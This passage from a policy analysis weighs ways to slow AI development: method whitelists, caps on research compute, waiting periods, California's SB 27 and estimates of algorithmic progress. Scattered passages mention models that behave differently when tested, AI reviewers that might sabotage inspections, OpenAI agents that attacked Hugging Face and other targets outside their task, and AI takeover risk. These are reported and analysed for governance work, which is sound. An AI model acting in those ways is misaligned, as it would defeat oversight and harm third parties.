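- **Attention:** the standard type, in which the model compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier token
- **Optimizer:** AdamW, which is already in common use
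- **Depth:** 24 to 96 layers
- **Width:** 2,048 to 12,288 numbers to represent each token in each layer

A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with depth × width². The largest permitted model is 4 times as deep and 6 times as wide as the smallest, so it has about 4 × 6² = 144 times as many parameters. The template therefore allows a large increase in model size, which only a separate compute cap would limit.

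Suppose a developer tries four ways of improving its model:

| Change | Example template | MIRI whitelist, in a monitored run |
|---|---|---|
| A new attention method | Catches it | Catches it |
| Better training data | Misses it | Catches new ways of selecting or generating data, but perhaps not better material |
| New reinforcement learning tasks | Misses them | Catches a new algorithm, but perhaps not new tasks |
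| A tool-using program built around the model | Misses it | Misses it |

A change to the attention method is the easiest to detect. If the new model compares each token with only a few earlier ones, an inspector can see this in the training code.

The template does not mention data, so a developer could discard poor web pages or have a stronger model write clear explanations to train the new one. The MIRI whitelist would cover the techniques for doing this. But it is unclear whether a developer would break any rule by buying better textbooks and processing them with a listed filter. Scher expects data improvements to be hard to define, and suggests limiting the amount of AI-written text, the models that may write it or the subjects it covers. Inspectors would also need proof that the developer trained on the data it showed them, and the methods for providing that proof are not ready.

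New reinforcement learning tasks raise a similar problem. A developer might add 10,000 programming exercises with automatic checks while keeping its architecture, optimizer and training algorithm the same. The MIRI draft treats reinforcement learning algorithms as methods but does not mention tasks, although writing them arguably counts as data generation. Inspectors would at least have access to the exercises, and the technical body could check whether they were teaching the model to do AI research.

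The tool-using program might let the model search the web, run code and check its work before answering. These steps don't change the model's parameters, so they fall outside the draft's definition of a method. The research restrictions might still apply, because the draft's commentary extends them to better algorithms for running models. The technical body would also watch for new prompting techniques that make old models more capable.

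A stricter template could also specify the data sources, the filters and the reinforcement learning tasks. It would block more improvements, but developers would find it harder to correct a model's faults or train it for a new use. It would still not cover the tool-using program unless it governed how people use the model.

### Plan A: open research and a preference for compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends allowing new algorithms by default, whereas a whitelist prohibits them in monitored runs until countries agree to allow them. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies keep doing research, but all of it is public. Governments, rival companies or outside experts can argue for a ban on a method that worries them, but it stays legal unless the countries agree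 to prohibit it.

The Consortium, the group of countries in the deal, also tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs. Of the two components of effective compute, it lets physical compute grow and tries to hold back algorithmic efficiency, because chips are easier to control than ideas. A secret project can copy an algorithm as soon as it learns how the algorithm works, even if it has too few chips to copy a huge training run.

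Regulators would steer companies towards algorithms that are harder to copy, such as huge collections of reinforcement learning tasks, software designed together with the hardware it runs on, and scale-dependent innovations, which help little in small training runs and more in large ones. They would discourage new architectures and better optimizers where they could, because these spread easily. Companies would probably also have less reason to look for new algorithms if they could not keep their discoveries secret and profit from them.

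Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan does not try to stop algorithmic progress entirely. Modest measures can slow progress, but stopping it could require authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of the economy. A long halt is also risky because arms control deals tend to collapse eventually and a country could cheat. Plan A assumes that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and estimates that a secret project of that size would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan therefore has the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans.

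### Disputes over Plan A

One reader of the scenario objected that it would not stop researchers from finding a fundamentally more efficient way for machines to learn, and that open research would then spread the method to every secret project in the world. A defender of the plan called this overstated, citing the preference for compute, the option of a ban and the weaker incentive to search for such methods. The reader was not persuaded, because nothing in the plan penalises researchers for sharing what they know. Google shared the transformer by publishing it, and the reader thinks most scientific progress has come from such sharing. If so, removing the profit from secrecy would take away only part of the motive for research.

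One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them, but worried that limits on what researchers may say would leave the public less able to judge the risks of AI. The reader's alternative was for American and Chinese officials to watch each other's laboratories but keep the findings from everyone else. Another participant objected that both governments would then know about an extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The reader conceded that this would be very dangerous and defended the restrictions mainly as a way to gain time.

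The objection to Plan A is strong if a breakthrough needs only modest hardware, because a single publication could then make the compute controls useless. It is much weaker if the most important algorithms work only in very large training runs.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) makes a different complaint, that the plan does not explain how countries would decide what to ban. It cites an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from little data. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because safety checks before release mean less if a model can pick up new abilities afterwards. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, the Consortium bans practices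 that most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

The critic points out that agreements normally replace this sort of contest with rules. The stakes here are unusually high because under Plan A each country could destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. A government might not sign without knowing what would happen before a dispute reached that stage. The critic doubts that there is a better procedure, since one that suited the United States would tend not to suit China.

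One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt something better. The author thought open research and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. That may be true once the deal exists, but it does not answer the critic's point that the lack of rules could prevent countries from making one.

MIRI's draft does have a procedure that would settle the continual-learning case differently. If the technique were not on the whitelist, American opposition would be enough to keep it out of monitored runs, and no president would need to make a call. The same veto would let either country block a harmless method for years, perhaps to protect its own companies.

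### Safer designs and the problem of deciding what is new

A fixed list could also block safer designs. Scher and colleagues believe today's methods are very likely to produce AI agents whose goals conflict with human interests, yet a list drawn up now would consist of those methods. Alexander hopes researchers will eventually replace current models with more mathematical systems that people can prove are safe. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could train such a system above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had listed its methods.

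The body could approve new designs, and developers could try them in smaller runs first. The agreement also doesn't restrict safety research as such, but a safer method may also make models more capable. Training on human ratings, for example, made language models less likely to produce harmful answers but also far more useful. A similar method discovered under the agreement might count as restricted research, and its inventor would have to persuade both superpowers that the gain in safety justified the gain in capability.

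A fixed list of approved designs may preserve a useful safety feature as well as known faults. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which gives people a chance to notice bad intentions. Competition could push developers towards designs that reason in a form nobody can read, but the list could exclude those designs.

Whoever administers the list must also decide what counts as new. Suppose an engineer rewrites the attention code from the example template so that it gives the same outputs but moves less data in and out of the chip's memory. The change is legal if the template specifies only the formula, but the engineer needs permission if it specifies the code. The rewrite looks like routine maintenance, yet it may make training considerably faster.

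Scher's proposed review would accept a method if it was already known or was irrelevant to frontier AI. Relevance is hard to judge early. Google researchers tested the transformer mainly on translation when they introduced it in 2017. One reader of the MIRI draft suggested requiring researchers to name a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions, or banning any system that still works well when copied into another field. The transformer's inventors could have satisfied the first rule by naming translation. The second would have banned the transformer, but only after people had tried it in other fields and learned how useful it was.

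A member of MIRI's team replied that they had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII. Seven months after the draft, Scher's paper still leaves open which research to restrict. This gap is serious because every company with a promising idea would have a reason to present it as a small variation on a listed method.

AI could do much of the reviewing. A model would read a company's code and research documents and report only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see the company's secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure that every review took place and that nobody had tricked the model. They would also have to trust the model not to sabotage the process, even though the agreement exists because people do not trust advanced AI.

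The technical body could also test finished models for improvements that their declared compute and methods do not explain. An unexpectedly high score would justify investigation but not prove a violation, because researchers still cannot reliably predict what a given training run will produce. A low score would not clear the developer either, since some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently.

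## Limiting the compute spent on AI research, and delaying the use of new models

A list of approved methods works only if somebody can decide what counts as a new one. Two other limits avoid that problem by restricting the research process, whatever ideas it produces. A cap on research compute reduces the number of experiments and AI research agents a developer can run. A waiting period keeps a new model out of AI research for a while after its training, so an older model has to do the work.

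Proposals to limit the compute spent on AI research and to delay the use of new models went from blog posts to draft legislation in about four months. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to start in the United States alone. One proposal would have companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

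### How auditors would measure research compute

A cap on AI research compute requires a reliable accounting of how a company uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how to produce one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

The company starts by logging every job on its chips and the GPU-hours each job uses (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). For an experiment, the log includes its owner, its code and data, any further jobs the experiment started and any AI agent that launched it. For a customer's request, the log includes the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the result.

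The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, and sorts the jobs with a mixture of AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result, before and after a company moves compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
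| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If customer work that feeds back into training counts as capability research too, its share falls from 66% to 20%.

The company would publish these figures, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that an outside auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as something other than capability research, chosen at random with a higher chance of selection for projects that use more compute. The auditor would check the whole report. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty, so they suggest that companies initially include the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and later in financial filings.

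A company could still cheat by doing research on somebody else's chips or by labelling capability research as something harmless. Dean and Larsen say mislabelling can happen without an outright lie, since staff under pressure to meet a target will tend to classify doubtful cases in the company's favour. They consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to get around it.

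How good that is depends on what the 6% refers to. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more research compute than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported research compute, the true figure would be at most about 16%, so the error would hardly matter.

### Telling capability research from safety research

Suppose a safety team builds a tool that shows why a model writes faulty code. The tool might expose deliberate sabotage, but engineers could also use it to correct ordinary mistakes, which would make the next model a better programmer and AI researcher.

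Dean and Larsen would count this work as capability research, because their definition covers anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The rule is hard to exploit, but it makes safety teams compete with everyone else for the same small compute allowance. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains with compute from the other categories.

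In their August proposal, Lifland and colleagues mostly avoid the question by having companies publish their safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for it alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The requirement would start at about 5% of compute, which would be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results and most of the code, but could withhold details such as the model's architecture. Auditors with access to the full records would make sure companies published any capability gains. If the arrangement worked, the minimum could rise to 25%.

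Having to publish the details may also lead a company to keep its best models and production code out of safety experiments, which would make the research less informative about the systems that matter. Safety research would still produce some capability gains. When Lifland and colleagues model the plan, they assume that the 25% for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research would, which doubles the effective allowance for capability research from 5% to 10%.

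### What a 15% cap might achieve

The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to put something more durable in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

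The estimate depends on when the cap starts. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect full automation of AI research in 2027, so a cap that starts late in the year might miss much of the period it is meant to slow. No law could now impose a cap by January, so one starting then would have to be voluntary. The estimate also assumes that less compute would slow researchers down, which is disputed.

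### Share caps and absolute caps

A cap on the share of compute does not hold research compute down for long if the company keeps buying chips. Going from 64% of the total to 15% is a cut of 64 / 15 ≈ 4.3 times. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, research compute is back at its old level after *t* years, where:

2.5^t = 4.27, so t = ln 4.27 / ln 2.5 ≈ 1.58 years, or 19 months

The table follows a company that starts with 100 units of compute and compares the 15% share with a fixed limit of 15 units:

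| Months after the cap starts | Total compute | Research with no cap (64%) | Research under a 15% share cap | Research under a cap of 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64 | 15 | 15 |
| 12 | 250 | 160 | 37.5 | 15 |
| 19 | 427 | 273 | 64 | 15 |
| 24 | 625 | 400 | 94 | 15 |

The share cap keeps the company's research compute 19 months behind where it would have been, but that compute still grows 2.5-fold a year. The estimated delay of one year is shorter, which is plausible because research depends on more than compute.

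A share cap also gives companies a reason to buy more compute. Under a 15% cap, a company can add one unit of research compute for every 6.7 units it buys, provided it finds another use for the other 5.7. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival is allowed to use ten times as much compute for research.

An absolute cap removes that incentive and gets tighter relative to the company's size every year. To match this with a share cap, a regulator would have to lower the share from 15% to 6% after one year and 2.4% after two. Better algorithms would still raise the company's effective compute.

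The main drawback of the absolute cap is that research compute can jump further when the cap is lifted. In the example, lifting the absolute cap after two years would let research compute jump 27-fold overnight, compared with 4.3-fold for the share cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that if an international agreement collapsed, a large stock of chips outside capability research could cause a very fast takeoff.

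Shares are somewhat easier to audit because mistakes cancel out, but only if they affect all of a company's chips equally. If two chips count as equal but one does twice as much useful work in training, a company that reserves the better chips for research can get up to twice as much research done while reporting the same share.

### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He warned that a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over much of the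 internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models are capable enough for that research, and an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The essay calls for outside evaluators inside each company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with China. Some agreements between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult.

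The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, rejects a pause but outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially.

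In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested limiting companies to models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

A simple example shows how much the length matters. Suppose a company finishes a better research model every 90 days:

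- **14 days:** The newest model can help for 76 of the 90 days before its successor arrives.
- **90 days:** The company always works with the previous model.
- **Nine months:** The company works with a model three generations old.

If AI then speeds up the work so much that a new model arrives every 30 days, even the 90-day wait leaves the company three generations behind. A waiting period holds the company back little while progress is slow and more as the loop speeds up, whereas a share cap has its main effect at the start. Lifland and colleagues count this in favour of waiting periods, because extra time is most valuable late in the process, when the risks are higher and AI can help more with safety research. They add that people who doubt the loop will ever run fast have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to change little.

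Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the delays with the AI Futures Project's model. These are medians of very wide ranges:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

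The second delay is longer because the waits add up over successive models. For the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might hardly have to wait.

These delays are short by Amodei's own standard. In his first essay he hoped for an extra year or two, but the proposed legal minimum would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. An agency could extend the delay, but would have to do so early.

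Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland's model suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect may be small because research can continue during the delay.

Other critics consider the 14 days close to worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had taken the first essay as an offer to slow down to 50, now thinks the offer is closer to 85, and wants the car to stop. Over six more generations of Claude, a number Häggström uses for illustration, the delays would total only twelve weeks. Lifland is more favourable, because even a short trial gives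 a company practice in keeping a model out of its own research.

To enforce a waiting period, auditors would also have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible after some trial and error, and would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. Each exemption would raise the same classification problem as the tool that finds faulty code.

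A government could use both compute caps and waiting periods. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post from the same group, concludes that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. It recommends combining them if politics allows, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

### California's SB 27

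A California bill does combine them. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The legislature has not yet considered it. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, expects the session to begin in earnest on 4 January.

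Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the limits in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, so their long list of its faults is more credible than their praise.

The limits apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including staff pay, in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker expects them to cover the five fastest-moving companies but does not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

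From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of their compute that these developers could spend on frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank.

The waiting period runs from the last change to a frontier model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, test it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve architectures or training. The length of the period is also left blank. Even a small update to a model would start a new wait, which closes one gap in Amodei's wording.

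**Adjustment.** California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027, it could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, as Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains. Total compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the office would have to cut the permitted share by about a fifth every quarter to keep research compute level. Because it would have to justify each cut, it may not keep up.

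Lifland and colleagues hope the bill could gain a year or so, which they call quite optimistic. Their biggest worry is that both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with a smaller, newly trained model. Because of algorithmic progress, that model may already be better than the larger models old enough to have passed a waiting period of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. Without that change, the waiting period might do little, and the cap could be weakened in the same way.

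They also fear that the bill is too late and too weakly enforced. Developers would publish monthly reports on their compute use, but independent checks would become compulsory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts, and the regulator could not conduct its own audits before then. Each developer could choose how to count operations and could assign its chips to minimize the research share it reports. A startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach the developer. For each violation, the attorney general could seek a daily fine of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, but there are no criminal penalties.

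Some of these faults are easy to fix while the bill is still a draft. The missing numbers matter more, because the current text is compatible with both a 50% cap and two-week wait and a 15% cap and nine-month wait.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill and expects good objections to its key provisions. A year earlier, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively, but now considers that risk worth taking. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports the bill, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will. The pseudonymous commentator Roon supports other provisions but has mixed feelings about the bill, mainly because of the cap on a fraction of compute.

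California lawmakers may also choose a stricter measure, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which is part of a separate package described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Congress could override much of this with the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

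### Khanna's federal proposal

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed a ban instead of a limit on speed. As of 29 September 2026, he had released a summary of the Human Control Over AI Act but had not introduced the bill, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026).

The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that alter their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, write safety rules and regulate the advanced chips the companies use. Auditors inside each company would report directly to the agency. Unlike SB 27, the bill would allow criminal charges against employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed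 an unauthorised system.

The effect of the ban would depend on its definition of self-improvement. Amodei describes a spectrum from AI writing code to filter data, which companies have used for years, to models that build their successors with no human involvement. A ban on that last stage would still allow today's partly automated research and might not take effect until the danger was already close. A ban on any AI help with AI research would stop much of the work leading companies do now. A share cap or a waiting period can slow research in the middle of the spectrum without anyone having to decide where self-improvement begins.

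### Doubts about slowing research

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing, and wants people to develop better mechanisms first so that officials do not adopt a bad one. SB 27 addresses the vagueness by turning the idea into legal text, but it does not address the flaws.

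Some would wait for clearer signs of danger. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. Companies would get incentives to move resources out of those activities only after the activities crossed a threshold. This avoids giving up benefits such as new medicines for a danger that may not appear. But somebody has to measure the danger in time, which is difficult if AI systems are changing every few weeks.

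Lifland and colleagues think limiting risk directly would be ideal in principle. Independent assessors would estimate, for example, whether a company stays below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. But they think these estimates would be subjective, and that companies would press the assessors to lower them. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is cruder, but it is the same for everyone and a breach is easier to prove.

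Slowing capability research may add little if safety research gets enough compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The regulator can reduce service to customers and delay each new capability, but only up to set limits. In the baseline case, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested also cuts capability research, but lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

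Gan's result challenges Dean and Larsen's example, where most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. But it assumes that safety research reliably turns compute into lower risk, and the limits on delay rule out a long slowdown from the start. If the hard part of safety research is waiting for people to understand a problem, extra time will help more than extra chips.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes letting the self-improvement loop run under close supervision. A research model would work in an isolated environment, and all its actions would pass through a gateway that records them and can stop them. Routine work would go ahead at full speed, but changing the training process or creating a successor model would need written approval from people. The plan slows the loop only where a person has to sign off, so it depends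 on that person understanding what the AI has done.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. They conclude that the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and could use it to speed up again. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if export controls on chips broke down, or if China pooled its compute and the United States could not.

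## How fast better algorithms wear down a fixed cap

How long a cap on training compute keeps a capability out of reach depends on how far the compute needed for that capability exceeds the cap today and how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

### The arithmetic of erosion

Suppose a capability needs C FLOP of training compute today, and better algorithms divide that figure by g every year. After t years, a developer needs C / g^t FLOP. The capability fits under a cap of K FLOP once C / g^t has fallen to K, which gives:

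t = ln(C / K) / ln(g)

A model trained with 10^26 FLOP used a hundred times as much compute as the MIRI cap of 10^24 allows. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g = 3 each year, developers could build an equally capable model under the cap after ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years. If g is 10, they could do it after two years.

Lowering the cap adds less time than one might expect, because how long a cap lasts grows only with the logarithm of the gap. A cap ten times lower lasts 2.1 years longer at g = 3 and one year longer at g = 10.

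Progress can also come in jumps. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the transformer improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute would. At g = 3, that equals ln(7.2) / ln(3) ≈ 1.8 years of ordinary progress. If researchers made an equally large advance just after governments adopted the cap, only 2.4 of the 4.2 years would remain. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimates the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold in large training runs, and a 50-fold jump would leave less than eight months. Forecasts shouldn't routinely add such a jump, because the historical average already covers the years in which the transformer arrived. But an average of threefold a year doesn't guarantee that a cap will last 4.2 years.

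The formula gives the earliest date, which applies to a developer that knows the best methods. A company whose methods are a year out of date needs another year. The formula also assumes that the cap does not slow research and that g is the same for training runs of every size, although some methods help large runs much more than small ones.

### Measuring the yearly gain

To measure g, researchers hold performance fixed and compare compute. The most direct way is to train a model with and without particular methods, as Josephson's team at the University of Chicago did with a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They calculated how many times as much compute the model would need without the methods to reach the same pretraining loss. This ratio, called the "compute-equivalent gain", was about 3.5 for three common methods together. Researchers took years to find those three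 methods, so the figure is not a yearly rate.

Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly rate from more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and its date. The improvement over time that size and data don't explain is the gain from better algorithms. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold fall each year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

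Comparing only two models can be very misleading. Josephson notes that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. The two came out five months apart, so treating the difference as a trend would imply that training efficiency improves about 300-fold a year. Much of the difference exists because DeepSeek used a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each token, and Meta did not.

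Later estimates are mostly higher than Ho and colleagues' estimate, but less rigorous. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, compared with 1.68-fold in a paper his team published in 2020. MIRI's draft of late 2025 still used threefold a year.

Cotra estimates that algorithms at Anthropic are now improving two to three times as fast as before. If they used to improve threefold a year, the gain for 2026 would be roughly 9-fold (3^2, or two years of progress in one) to 27-fold (3^3, or three years in one).

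| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time until a 10^26 FLOP capability fits under 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's team, 2020 | Image recognition | 1.68-fold | 8.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 4.4 years (2.8 to 7.8) |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Leading language models, a guess | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| Calculated from Cotra, 2026 | All algorithmic gains at Anthropic | 9- to 27-fold | 1.4 to 2.1 years |

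These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so they left out most of what developers gain from reinforcement learning. Cotra started from METR's measure of progress on benchmarks, which includes those gains. Amodei's fourfold figure may also include better hardware, which makes training cheaper without getting more out of each FLOP. The period also matters, because AI did little of the research before 2024.

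Small disagreements about the role of algorithms also lead to very different values of g. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60% or 80% of AI progress. Suppose the rest comes from training compute, which grows 2.5-fold a year. If algorithms supply 60% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute, then g = 2.5^(0.6/0.4) ≈ 4. If they supply 80%, g = 2.5^(0.8/0.2) ≈ 39. Going from 60% to 80% would shorten the life of the 10^24 cap in the example from 3.4 years to 15 months.

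Threefold a year is therefore probably too low an estimate for a leading company in 2026. Tenfold is plausible, but nobody outside the companies has measured the rate directly.

### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which might have settled the matter. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards, and considered this urgent enough to show competitors where OpenAI stood.

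Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how a model's loss is calculated. The model reads a text it has not trained on and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over every token in the text. On part of OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), so it typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−0.91, or 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to a probability of 47%.

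In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is four- to tenfold, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

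Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November. OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about ten weeks at the new rate, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old rate.

The data do not support the conclusion that algorithms are improving seven times as fast as before. If they were, and g used to be 3, it would now be 3^7, or about 2,200, and a hundredfold gap would close in seven months.

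gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied all those improvements together and then used computing power it already had for a few larger runs. In that case, much of the steep line is the company catching up, and gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

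The average over a longer period partly supports the catching-up explanation. Between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, less than twice METR's earlier rate and about a quarter of the later one. A genuine acceleration could produce the same average, so the data cannot yet distinguish the two explanations. If the loss keeps falling at the later rate through 2027, catching up will be a much less convincing explanation.

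The measurements have weaknesses. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The test text was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

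### Anthropic's loss record

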